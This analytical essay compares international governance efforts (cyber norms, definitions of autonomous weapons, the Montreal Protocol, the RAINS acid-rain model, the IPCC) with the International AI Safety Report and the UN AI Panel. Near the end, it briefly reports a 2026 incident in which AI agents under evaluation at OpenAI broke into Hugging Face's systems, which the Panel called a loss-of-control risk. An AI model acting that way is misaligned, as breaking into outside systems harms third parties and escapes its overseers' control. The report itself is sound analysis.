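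A forecast of how many serious hacks to expect would not have helped this group, because the experts disagreed about whether an operation such as wiping a bank's records could ever justify a military response. They also had reason to worry about who would decide which state was responsible, since a country with strong intelligence services and armed forces would be best placed to accuse another and then act.

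In 2018 the General Assembly created two rival processes. It approved a Russian proposal for a working group open to all states by 119 votes to 46, and an American proposal for another expert group by 138 votes to 12. The UN has 193 members, so at least 64 countries voted for both. Most governments evidently did not think that choosing a forum meant choosing between two views of the threat.

Both groups produced agreed reports in 2021 that reaffirmed the texts of 2013 and 2015, so neither side had to reargue points it had already won. The chair of the open working group moved disputed points into a summary under his own name. The smaller group mentioned humanitarian law but added that it applies only in armed conflict and that recalling its principles does not legitimise conflict. This answered part of Cuba's objection, though Cuba was not a member of that group. Later that year, the United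 States and Russia jointly sponsored a resolution welcoming both reports.

The talks continued after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A second open working group set up a directory of officials whom governments could contact during a cyber incident. Its title referred to security "of and in the use of" information technology, which Western governments could read as being about networks and Russia could read as including content. In July 2025 the group agreed to create a permanent UN mechanism (Digital Watch, *Agenda item 5*, 2025). Its chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, called the text a "finely balanced package" and asked for only small, precise changes. Delegates wanted a single process this time, but many were disappointed that a voluntary checklist of practical steps was dropped from the main report, according to Digital Watch. The states agreed to hold the mechanism's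 organisational session by March 2026.

Negotiators of the UN convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, dealt with content more directly. Russia's first draft included offences such as extremism. The final treaty's content offences mainly cover sexual images of children and intimate images shared without consent. Governments on both sides already treated these as crimes, so the negotiators could agree on them without a common theory of information security.

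### How a definition can decide the answer

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Since 2012 the American military has defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. British military doctrine used to reserve the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's broader intent. Britain could therefore say that it had no autonomous weapons and did not plan to build any, while operating weapons that might have met the American definition.

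China's definition was narrower still. In 2018 it listed five features of the weapons it wanted to discuss, and in 2022 it used them to describe "unacceptable" systems. To meet the definition, a weapon must be lethal, work without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn by itself in ways that go beyond what people expect. It must have all five features, so an off switch is enough to make it acceptable. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so China could support a ban on these systems without giving up anything it was likely to use.

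The talks produced several other definitions. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". It added that a weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters for its targets. In August 2026 China proposed limiting the definition to weapons that are designed to kill people and can do so. The table applies four definitions to five kinds of weapon.

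| Weapon | China's "unacceptable" systems | Draft of December 2025 | China's proposal of August 2026 | Working text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at one tank that a soldier has chosen | No | Arguable | No | No |
| Ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles | No | Yes | No | Probably |
| Drone that searches for hours for any enemy radar and can be recalled | No | Yes | No | Yes |
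| Drone that searches for enemy soldiers and can be recalled | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Self-learning weapon that kills indiscriminately and cannot be stopped | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Navies have used guns like the one in the second row since about 1980, and companies have sold radar-hunting drones for decades. China's first definition covers only the kind of weapon in the last row, which nobody is known to have.

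The probability that an autonomous weapon will kill a civilian before 2030 is close to zero under China's first definition and close to 100% under the December 2025 draft, by which the event may already have happened. Two experts with the same beliefs about every weapon in the table could give these two answers if they used different definitions. Averaging their answers would give about 50%, a figure neither expert would accept under either definition.

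Forecasters can avoid the problem by dropping the disputed term. They could ask how many countries will, by 2028, have a drone that chooses its own human targets, which both Chinese and American experts could answer. (The UN Panel could not take up this question, because its mandate excludes military AI.) But knowing the number would not be enough for governments to decide whether to restrict such drones. The same problem could arise with "superintelligence", given how broadly the American government now uses the term.

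### Arguing over the words

By the expert group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the draft had a new clause excluding any weapon for which the people planning or carrying out the attack had chosen the specific target or group of targets. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that much depended on the words "group of targets".

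Pakistan's delegate pointed out that soldiers normally define a group by its characteristics, such as "tanks in this area". If that counted as choosing the targets, the exclusion would cover the weapons that had led states to start the talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross made the same point and asked for the wording "group of specific targets". Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only when people had also chosen the time and circumstances of the attack, because it was worried about the delay between launch and attack. A soldier who fires a missile knows roughly what will be at the target because the missile arrives quickly, but civilians may arrive while a drone circles for days.

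China wanted to delete the sentence under which a weapon still met the definition if people had set only its potential targets, because it thought the sentence might cover missiles. Israel and India preferred "designed to" over wording about what a weapon can do and, like the United States, they asked for the words "with lethal force". Russia wanted the definition to mention causing death.

The dispute over "lethal" was old. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* says the chair tried in September 2025 to define it as the capacity to cause death. Norway explained in 2026 why the alternatives would not work. If a weapon counted as lethal only when it killed someone, nobody could classify it until it had fired. If it counted only when its makers had designed it to kill people, the definition would leave out weapons built to destroy vehicles or buildings, and intentions are hard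 to prove.

On the last day, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, gave his understanding of the text for the record. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, and that the group had considered proposals based on its purpose but had not adopted them. A weapon that picks its own targets within a category such as tanks would still meet the definition. China, Russia, India and Israel had all wanted a narrower definition but joined the consensus.

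States gave up less to reach this consensus than it may appear. The December 2025 draft contained a paragraph directing states to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair removed it the day before the session ended. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations. The definition was only a working one, which states could change later.

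*International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) predicted that the group would probably not reach consensus, and that even if it did, negotiations on a binding treaty might not start until after 2026. The group did reach consensus, but the prediction about when negotiations would start was right.

### The votes and the Review Conference

Most governments want rules on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly's disarmament committee has voted on the subject every year since 2023, when 164 states supported the first resolution and five, including Russia and India, opposed it. Support fell to 161 states in 2024 and 156 in 2025. The 2025 resolution asked the Geneva group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The United States voted against it, after voting in favour in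 2023. In October 2026 the number in favour rose to 163 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

These resolutions are not binding, and in Geneva a single state can block a decision. The convention's parties held their Review Conference there from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules for these weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but accepted that others might view it less favourably.

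Accounts differ on who was responsible. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition, while the advocacy groups in the ABC News report mainly blamed Russia.

### Do the definitions just follow military interests?

A sceptic could say that the argument about definitions was never sincere, and that governments first decide which weapons they want to keep and then write a definition that excludes those weapons. As with Cold War seismology, one test is whether settling the disputed point brought a deal closer.

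Russia evidently had objections that no definition would have removed. The week after the expert group agreed on a definition, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to control its own weapons (transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). States also accepted a fairly broad definition only once they were sure that it would not oblige them to do anything, which suggests that they had been resisting the obligations more than the words. The same was true of the voluntary cyber norms.

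But military interests do not fully explain states' positions. In August Russia asked for the definition to include weapons whose sensors, controls and munitions are in separate units, while Israel wanted to keep external components out. Russia would be unlikely to ask for a wider definition if it cared only about escaping the rules. France and Germany have large arms industries, yet they were among 39 states that called the broader June draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The American vote changed between 2023 and 2025 along with the administration, although the military uses of autonomy changed much less. In the cyber talks, the Russian and Chinese concept of information security reflects a fear of political unrest at least as much as any military plan.

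Military interests therefore explain Russia's refusal in November better than they explain the whole dispute over definitions. A government can also use a convenient definition to hide those interests, by publicly supporting a ban that it knows would cover none of its weapons. Negotiators could expose this by asking each government to apply its definition to a list of real weapons, as in the table. They can also sometimes agree on a single case without defining the general term, as the American and Chinese presidents did in 2024 when they affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

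## Scientific assessment in environmental treaties

Environmental negotiators have had less trouble with definitions than the autonomous weapons group, because a tonne of sulphur means the same thing in every country. Their difficulty has been uncertain science, so from the 1980s they built regular scientific assessment into their treaties. Governments came to agree on a scientific account of ozone loss, acid rain in Europe and climate change. They then adopted strict obligations on ozone and sulphur, but not on climate.

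### Signing before the cause was known

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer. In the early 1970s the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, as a growing source of chlorine, which destroys ozone. Early forecasts of the damage were mild. *The Antarctic ozone hole* (Douglass, Newman and Solomon, 2014) describes a 1982 evaluation by the American National Academy of Sciences, which suggested a loss of 5–9% over a century if CFC use kept growing at the 1977 rate. In 1985, British scientists reported that October ozone levels over Antarctica had already dropped by about 30%. No study had predicted a loss that large, or one in that place and season.

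Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still debating what had caused the hole. For the main CFCs, they agreed to freeze consumption at its 1986 level and later to halve it. This was one answer to the evidence dilemma, because they acted early but with limits that they could revise as they learned more. The procedure in the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) now works like this:

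1. At least every four years, the parties review the limits using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information.
2. At least a year before each review they convene panels of experts, who must report within a year.
3. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposed change in the limits to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
4. The parties try to reach consensus. If they cannot, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
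5. The change, called an adjustment, binds every party, normally six months after the UN circulates the decision.

The last step is unusual in international law because an adjustment binds even the parties that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical to the treaty is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 1987, governments had therefore settled which gases they would control and how they would make decisions, but left the numbers open to adjustment.

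### How the limits tightened

The first panels began work in 1989 and reported the same year. Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), told delegates that the reports' most important conclusion was that the Montreal Protocol must be strengthened (UNEP, *Final Report*). In London in June 1990, the parties agreed on tighter limits, effective March 1991 (*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). They tightened the limits again in Copenhagen in 1992. The table shows how much of the main CFCs a developed country could consume under each version, as a share of its 1986 consumption.

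| Version | Limit in 1994 | Limit in 1996 | Limit in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| London, 1990 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% | 0 | 0 |

*Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels* (Albritton and Kuijpers, 1999) sets the experts' findings beside each of these decisions. Before London, scientists had attributed the Antarctic ozone hole to man-made chlorine and bromine and had detected winter ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere. Before Copenhagen, they found losses outside the tropics in spring and summer too. The technology panel's engineers and industry experts had also identified enough substitutes to phase out nearly all CFCs by 1995–1997. Governments therefore had both a scientific reason to tighten the limits and an estimate from the technology panel of how quickly they could do so.

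The panels were sometimes wrong. The 1994 assessment projected larger ozone losses than occurred over the next few years, and by 1998 the experts had lowered their estimate of the damage from the pesticide methyl bromide by a third. The treaty allows the parties to adjust such figures as well as the limits, so they could correct an error without causing a scandal.

Governments chose the panels' members and set their terms of reference, but did not edit their findings. The scientists settled the conclusions and the summary among themselves at a week-long review. Developing countries, which had used few CFCs, got ten extra years to comply and a fund to cover their additional costs. Without that help, agreement about the chemistry would have given them little reason to join.

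### One computer model for a divided continent

Sulphur dioxide from power stations can travel hundreds of kilometres before it falls as acid rain. In the 1980s Norway and Sweden blamed much of the damage to their lakes on other countries, including Britain. In 1985, 21 governments signed a protocol to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels, and Britain refused to join. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that the negotiators reached that agreement without an integrated computer model. A flat percentage is easy to write down, but it does not take into account where the sulphur lands or where it is cheapest to remove.

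For the next protocol, negotiators used a model called RAINS. Its makers worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries had set up near Vienna in 1972. RAINS estimated each country's emissions and the cost of reducing them, then calculated where the sulphur would fall. It compared the result with the "critical load" of each area, the amount of acid that the local soil and water could absorb without damage. In simplified form, the sulphur falling on place *j* is

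*D*ⱼ = Σᵢ *t*ᵢⱼ *E*ᵢ,

where *E*ᵢ is the amount that country *i* emits and *t*ᵢⱼ is the share of it that lands on *j*. Users could choose a target for every place and ask for the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet all the targets.

Suppose that a forest receives 10 units of sulphur a year and can safely absorb 5. Negotiators agree to close 60% of that gap, so the amount reaching the forest must fall to 7. Country A emits 16 units, half of which land on the forest, and country B emits 20, a tenth of which do. If both countries cut their emissions by 30%, they meet the target by removing 10.8 units in total. Country A could also meet it alone by removing 6 units, at little more than half the cost if every unit costs the same to remove. But A would then pay the whole cost, and negotiators cannot use a model to settle whether that is fair.

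In June 1992 negotiators discussed 11 such scenarios, according to IIASA (1992). The next table gives later estimates for some of the options, taken from work by Tuinstra, Hordijk and Amann that MIT OpenCourseWare reproduces.

| Plan | Cut in emissions from 1980 | Annual cost (billion Deutschmarks) | Share of ecosystems protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries' existing plans | 29% | 15 | 78% |
| Flat 60% cut | 58% | 34 | 86% |
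| Closing 60% of the gap everywhere | 59% | 26 | 93% |
| Best available technology | 83% | 82 | 97% |
| Protocol as signed in 1994 | 53% | 29 | 90% |

Closing the gap would have cost 24% less than the flat cut and left half as much of the area unprotected. The treaty governments signed was worse than that plan on both counts, because they still bargained over their own targets, but it was much better than what they had been planning. Britain, which had rejected a 30% cut, accepted one of 80% by 2010.

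The RAINS model only partly explains Britain's change of mind. British electricity companies had begun replacing coal with gas in the early 1990s for commercial reasons, which made a large cut in sulphur emissions cheap. But RAINS helped governments with very different interests discuss a complicated set of unequal cuts without each producing its own science.

According to the MIT slides' summary, Tuinstra attributes the trust in RAINS mostly to how people used the model. Countries supplied the data themselves. The modellers worked within the 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution and kept in close contact with the negotiators, who also compared RAINS with two other models. Because negotiators without technical training quickly learned to query the model about the costs and effects of each proposal, according to IIASA, they could check for tricks if they suspected any.

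Hordijk and Amann (2007), who had both led work on the RAINS model, describe a common belief among scientists that a convincing forecast of the damage should be enough to make governments act. RAINS instead gave negotiators forecasts that depended on what they decided. It estimated how much sulphur would fall in a given place, and at what cost, if particular countries made particular cuts. Two governments could accept that estimate while disagreeing about which cuts countries would actually make.

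### How governments approve a climate report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, gives governments a much larger role in the assessment itself. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how it works. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects the authors, balancing expertise with region, gender and discipline. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of warming and ways to limit it. Instead of voting, the authors argue until they reach a conclusion they can all support. If they cannot agree, they may describe the competing interpretations.

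The IPCC uses a fixed vocabulary for probability. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "unlikely" at most 33%. A separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree about it. Readers can use these terms to follow a judgement over time. The IPCC called it "likely" in 2001 that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and "very likely" in 2007. In 2013 it called human influence "extremely likely" (at least 95%) to be the dominant cause.

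In 2014 David Budescu and colleagues reported tests in 24 countries, in which readers tended to interpret the IPCC's probability phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the phrases reduced the error. A body that publishes AI forecasts in the UN's six official languages should therefore print the numbers too.

When the chapters are finished, delegates from the IPCC's member governments, 195 in recent years, meet to approve a summary for policymakers line by line. The authors attend and can reject wording that contradicts their chapters, but they cannot make governments keep a sentence. Because delegates work by consensus, a few determined objectors can get a sentence removed.

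That happened in Berlin in April 2014, when delegates met to approve the summary on limiting emissions. The draft included charts that grouped countries by income and showed emissions growing fastest in upper-middle-income countries such as China. Governments were due to conclude a new climate agreement in Paris the following year, and several feared that these groupings would influence what each country had to do. Delegates removed the charts. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped to write the section on international cooperation, complained that they had also deleted almost three-quarters of that section's text. The removed material stayed in the longer report, and the objectors complained mainly about how it presented the data, not about whether the numbers were right. As with autonomous weapons, governments argued about categories because they expected obligations to follow from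 them.

### Accepted science, weaker commitments

By the end of 2014 governments had endorsed five rounds of IPCC reports, but their commitments lagged far behind the reports' findings. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required only developed countries to cut emissions, by about 5% on average, and the United States never ratified it. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C but let each country choose its own emissions target. UNEP estimated in 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3–2.5°C this century even if every country met its target. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

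Acting on climate change costs more than acting on ozone did. A few companies made CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy. Governments can agree completely on the cause and likely damage of climate change and still each prefer that someone else pay, much like the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

A government can approve a summary without committing itself to its findings. In October 2018, delegates approved an IPCC report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. American officials said at the time that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped the UN climate conference from "welcoming" the report.

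The United States has gone much further under President Trump's second administration. In February 2025 it kept American officials from attending an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, and NASA ended its support for the staff of the working group on limiting emissions. In January 2026 Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. American scientists can still write for the IPCC, and a group of universities had already begun to nominate them without the government. No new finding about the climate explains this reversal. The United States had helped to approve IPCC summaries for more than three decades, but this did not prevent a president who rejected the whole enterprise from ordering the withdrawal.

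### Does consensus hide the worst cases?

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Sea level is their best example. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18–59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because its authors could not agree on how to model them. In 2021 the IPCC gave likely ranges from 28 to 101 centimetres by 2100, depending on emissions, and said it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres.

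The 2007 figure was low because the experts had left out the ice flow before any delegate saw the text, so governments were not responsible. A panel free of government approval could make the same mistake. In 2007 the IPCC also erred in the other direction, printing a baseless claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The claim appeared in a chapter, which governments do not check line by line as they do the summary.

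Defenders of line-by-line approval reply that it gives governments a sense of ownership, because a delegation that has argued over every sentence cannot easily claim later that foreign scientists invented the problem. The climate talks lend this some support, since negotiators now argue mainly about money, timetables and fairness, and seldom about whether people are warming the planet. But the events of 2018 and 2026 suggest that this sense of ownership is easily lost when a government dislikes the policies that follow. Line-by-line approval also takes time. Assessment cycles last six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate politics has grown more bitter, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

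Omitting the extreme estimates would be a more serious fault in an assessment of AI. Most experts and officials can agree that AI will spread and cause some harm, but they disagree, for the most part, about whether something much worse is possible. A summary limited to statements everyone accepts would leave out that disagreement. To avoid this, experts could publish the full range of their members' estimates, with the reasons for the highest and lowest, and governments could approve only the list of questions.

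### Why some assessments changed policy

*Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992) offers an explanation based on "epistemic communities", networks of professionals who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Governments that do not understand a problem turn to these experts, who help them work out where their interests lie. The experts' influence lasts if members of the network gain positions in ministries and international secretariats.

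Haas's own study of ozone, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), fits this account but shows how much depends on power. Haas found that the scientists and their allies mattered most because they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. Once these two changed position, other governments and companies faced a different situation. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts more weight on companies, arguing that the ozone problem lent itself to a technological solution, which gave the firms that controlled the technology a central role.

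Methyl bromide offers a way to compare these explanations, because the same panels assessed it under the same treaty. Some farmers had no good substitute for it. Developed countries agreed to end most uses by 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions for that year equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. Expert advice evidently had more effect where an alternative was cheap. (The test is not perfect, since the experts had also come to think the pesticide less harmful.)

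Haas also writes that governments need experts to describe physical or social processes and the likely consequences of acting, not to guess at other states' intentions or the probability of single events. RAINS supplied the kind of information he says they need. A bare probability that AI will match human researchers by 2030 would not meet that need, even if accurate, because a government could not learn from it what difference its own choices could make.

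Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and colleagues compared many cases in their 2006 book *Global Environmental Assessments*. They found that assessments influence states that see them as relevant to their decisions, scientifically credible, and legitimate, meaning that the process was fair and took their concerns into account. States can judge the same report differently, and improving one of these qualities may damage another. At the Berlin meeting, for example, delegates removed the income groupings, which made the summary more acceptable to developing countries but less useful to anyone trying to share out emission cuts.

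RAINS did well on all three criteria because it used the negotiators' own data to address their questions within their convention. The IPCC's reports are credible to most governments and reasonably legitimate, but governments have not made commitments to match. The criteria are therefore better at explaining whether governments use an assessment than whether they will accept the cost of acting on it. They also depend on perception, so an unchanged report can lose legitimacy with one country's government after an election.

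### What would work for AI

Governments could separate an AI treaty's purpose from its numbers, as the Montreal Protocol does. The treaty might require safety tests for the most capable models and let the parties adjust which models count as new assessments arrive. This adjustment procedure would let the parties decide after seeing the evidence, whereas a trigger clause fixes in advance what will happen. But the procedure would have to be faster than the ozone parties' first use of theirs, which took 22 months from setting up the first panels to bringing tighter limits into force. In that time the task horizon would grow about 9-fold if it doubled every seven months and 45-fold if it doubled every four.

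A powerful state would also have to accept that others could outvote it. The original 1987 rule protected large users of CFCs by requiring that the two-thirds majority represent at least half of the parties' consumption. No country used that much, so none had a veto. Suppose an AI treaty weighted votes by computing power in the same way. By the UN Panel's figures, the United States has 75% and China has 15%, so the United States would have a veto and China would not. China would be very unlikely to agree to that. The United States would be very unlikely to agree to the present rule, because developing countries could help impose a limit on it.

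Secrecy is the largest obstacle to similar assessments of AI, because AI capabilities leave no trace that outsiders can measure. Like AI developers, CFC makers were few and private, but their products ended up in the air, where anyone could measure them. Albritton and Kuijpers report that the amounts of CFCs in the atmosphere matched the reported emissions, while the amounts of two substitutes were higher than expected.

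The ozone technology panel depended on industry's knowledge, and companies that expected to sell substitutes had a reason to share it. An AI developer has less to gain from sharing, because its most informative evidence may help competitors and a limit on advanced models would restrict its main product. The Montreal Protocol could rely on national statistics and air samples, but an AI treaty would probably have to require disclosure to inspectors.

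An AI version of RAINS is the most attractive idea and the hardest to carry out. One starting point is the Bayesian networks that Jackson and colleagues discuss, which are diagrams that trace the steps from a model's capability to a harm and give each link a probability. For a cyberattack, the network would make each stage depend on the success of earlier ones, and new test results would update the whole chain. Officials from rival governments could enter their own assumptions and see which ones caused their disagreement, as negotiators once did with assumptions about power stations and lakes. But the sulphur modellers had measurements for most of their links, whereas AI modellers would have to rely on expert judgement for many of theirs. They would also need a limit to aim for, and nobody has yet measured how much AI capability a society can safely absorb.

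## The AI assessment bodies at work

Governments already receive two scientific assessments of AI, the Safety Report and the UN Panel's preliminary report. Experts settled the text of both, without the line-by-line approval that government delegates give to the climate panel's summaries. This kept the work fast, but it also means no government has had to accept any particular sentence.

### Who writes and who can object

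UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the 40 members of the UN Panel, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. Each member promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. They first met in March 2026, elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and divided into seven working groups. According to the United Nations report, they finished the text about three months later, after meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online.

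The Safety Report goes through more layers of review. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a writing team of over 30 people who first send drafts to outside specialists. A later draft goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers adopt comments "where appropriate", so a government's nominee cannot veto a sentence.

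| | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The 2023 Bletchley summit | A General Assembly resolution |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Appoint the members |
| Writers | Independent experts led by Bengio | The 40 members |
| Who may object | Advisers, companies and civil society, without a veto | The members, under rules not yet published |
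| How dissent appears | As disagreement among unnamed experts | In a general disclaimer, and as a range of economic estimates |
| View of the future | Trends, four scenarios and probabilities from forecasting studies | Trends, and three stages without dates or probabilities |
| Subject | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and effects of non-military AI |

The first Safety Report, published in January 2025, had a wider scope that included bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It said that progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. AI then changed so quickly that two updates came out before the next full edition. The February 2026 edition judged that events had been largely consistent with rapid progress. It also narrowed the scope, partly to avoid duplicating the UN Panel, and added scenarios and forecasts to show policymakers the range of possible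 outcomes.

### Stages, scenarios and odds

The UN Panel describes the future of AI in three stages. For the short term, it lists larger models, mainstream use of models that reason step by step, and early agents that handle real tasks. For the medium term, it lists AI that can reason about causes, networks of cooperating agents, and robots that use AI. For the long term, it describes agents that organise and improve themselves, and exponential acceleration of the technology. The Panel does not say when any stage will begin or how likely it is, so nobody could prove the passage wrong.

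Part of the first stage had already happened, since Bengio and colleagues had reported five months earlier that reasoning systems were mainstream. The medium-term list also mixes prediction with hope. It includes mature tools for understanding how a model works internally and "established governance frameworks", although the Panel's report warns elsewhere that governance is falling behind.

The stages form a single path, with no alternative in which progress stalls. Bengio was more cautious when he presented the report in Geneva. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he said that nobody had a "crystal ball" and that progress might continue, plateau or accelerate, though he saw no sign of a slowdown.

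The Panel is much more exact about the recent past. It reproduces estimates by the research group Epoch AI that progress on a combined index of about 40 benchmarks sped up from 8.1 to 15.3 points a year in April 2024. METR's task horizon also began doubling faster in October 2024, every 4.6 months instead of every 6.6. The horizon would grow about 12-fold in two years at the older rate and 37-fold at the newer one. The Panel doesn't say which rate it expects to last.

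The Safety Report pairs each of the OECD's four scenarios with a historical comparison. A stall would resemble passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off around 1960, and a slowdown would resemble antibiotic discovery after the 1960s. Continued progress would resemble the steady doubling of computing power on chips, and acceleration would resemble the improvement in DNA sequencing after 2000. These comparisons make the scenarios easier to picture but give no reason to think one more likely than another.

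Ten months later, the stall scenario, which assumed that AI would hit fundamental limits after 2025, is very hard to defend. The best 50% time horizon rose from about two and a half hours in 2025 to an estimated 12 hours in 2026. A government can now largely discard that scenario, but it cannot calculate how much more likely the others have become, because nobody gave them probabilities.

Bengio and colleagues report probabilities from other people's studies. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Bengio and colleagues didn't have to agree on either figure, because they attributed both to the forecasters. The UN Panel could also report such figures without asking its members to choose between them.

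Even simple extrapolations need care. In the summary of their chapter on 2030, Bengio and colleagues write that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by then. In the main text, they put the growth at roughly 3,000-fold if the current trend continues. Fivefold annual growth produces the lower figure after three years and the higher one after five. Two negotiators could therefore cite the same report for figures that differ 25-fold.

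The two bodies also differ on what might slow AI down, and neither report explains why they differ. The UN Panel says a "double shortage" of energy and high-quality data hampers steady progress. Bengio and colleagues think energy will probably not stop the growth of computing power before the end of the decade, and that developers have several ways to find more data.

### The minimum that everyone accepts

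Ressa said in Geneva that the Panel's members had reached agreement by building "toward the center" and demanding the most evidence for the most contested findings. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

This rule suits findings about the present, because a member who doubts them can ask for another study. It works badly for events that have never happened, because the evidence that would satisfy a doubter does not exist yet. Suppose 30 members put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and the other 10 put it at 40%. All 40 could sign a sentence saying that the risk is real and uncertain, but a government that read it would not learn either estimate or that a quarter of the Panel was very worried.

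The Panel probably did reach agreement partly by leaving out disputed numbers about where AI is heading. Its task was to summarise existing research, and it cites the Safety Report, which contains the 20% and 8% estimates. But the members also had very little time, and no published record shows that they debated a probability and then dropped it. (The disclaimer itself shows signs of haste. It says that members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous".)

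On the economy, the Panel did publish disputed numbers. Under the conservative estimates it cites, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years. Under intermediate estimates, total output is 5–7% higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The Panel writes that such forecasts "span an order of magnitude", but the gain from a tenfold rise is more than a hundred times a 7% gain.

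The Panel then gives a median forecast of about 1.2% a year for the United States by 2030, from a large survey of experts. In the main text it calls this AI's contribution to productivity, but in a footnote it describes the same figure as total productivity growth. A contribution of 1.2% a year from AI alone would add up to about 13% over a decade, whereas 1.2% growth from all causes would not be unusual for the United States.

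According to the same footnote, most of the disagreement in the survey was between experts considering the same scenario for AI progress. They disagreed mainly about how labour markets would absorb the technology. If governments disagree in the same way, agreeing on a forecast of AI capabilities would not resolve most of their disagreement about the economic effects.

The Panel was just as careful in September. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the Panel's first short brief between annual reports. The brief covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together outside a laboratory.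 It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as a sign of safety. The brief shows that the Panel can respond to an event within months, though the Council on Foreign Relations says its briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

### Washington steps back and Beijing takes part

The United States let the resolution creating the Panel pass by consensus in August 2025, but six months later it asked for a recorded vote on the members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Another 72 of the UN's 193 members did not record a vote. Canada, Australia, Israel and South Korea, all close US allies, still joined an EU statement welcoming the Panel.

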